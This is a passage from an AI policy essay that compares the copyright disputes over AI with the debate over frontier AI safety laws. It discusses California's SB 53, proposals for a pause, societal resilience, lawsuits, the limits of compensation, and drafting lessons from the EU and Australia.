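By 2025 the two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. The California report accepts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause great harm. It also warns that early choices can be hard to undo. SB 53 contains mostly the kind of rule both sides support, which helps explain why it became law when SB 1047 did not.

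There is no agreement on how much evidence should justify a substantive rule. Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown because they expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, and conclusive proof of danger might come too late. Governments could decide in advance which findings would trigger which rules, since people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear might still agree on what to do if it does.

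In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question the focus on slowing down AI capabilities. They take rapid progress seriously, but expect its effects to be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents in their first tests. They want governments and other institutions to do more to strengthen society's ability to withstand harm from AI. Stronger computer security, for example, would be useful whether AI's effects arrive quickly or slowly. But building this resilience also takes time, and a law on AI models would not speed up work such as upgrading a hospital's computers.

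### Where copyright is a poor guide

Delay helps different groups in the two disputes. In Britain, rights holders could benefit from a stalemate over text and data mining because existing law favoured them. When a legislature fails to pass a frontier safety law, developers usually remain free to train and release models, subject only to general laws. Waiting preserves a government's options on safety only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

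Copyright owners also know what they could lose. Publishers and collecting societies had members and money, and a licensing market to defend, which helped them defeat two British plans. The possible victims of an engineered epidemic do not know who they are and have nothing to license. Safety groups and some researchers lobby on their behalf, but the British campaign's success is a poor guide to how much this lobbying can achieve.

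Lawsuits partly filled the gap on copyright by producing rulings and exposing companies' internal documents. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 American copyright cases against AI companies by September 2026. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight of them. A person who fears a future catastrophe usually has no injury to sue over yet, so courts are unlikely to reveal the danger in time. Incident reporting can reveal some dangers without a lawsuit, and the Australian public could have learned of the Medicare incident through it before September.

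Money is also a poor remedy for the worst harms. An author might accept Anthropic's payment for a pirated book as fair, but no payment can bring back people killed in an attack, and a company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. The prospect of paying compensation therefore gives developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, so rules have to apply before the harm occurs.

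These differences matter less for everyday harms. If a model breaks into a company's database, the company can sue, and money can repair much of the damage. Courts could develop the law on such cases as they have on copyright, though probably just as slowly and unevenly.

Several lessons about drafting do carry over from copyright to frontier models. The EU saved time on both copyright and safety by adding duties to a bill already under negotiation, and its code of practice could then fill in the details. The high-risk rules, like the copyright opt-out, suffered because they depended on technical standards that did not exist. Australia's sixth duty, to follow standards as they change, could have the same problem. A bill could avoid this by setting minimum requirements that apply from the first day, even if the standards are not ready.
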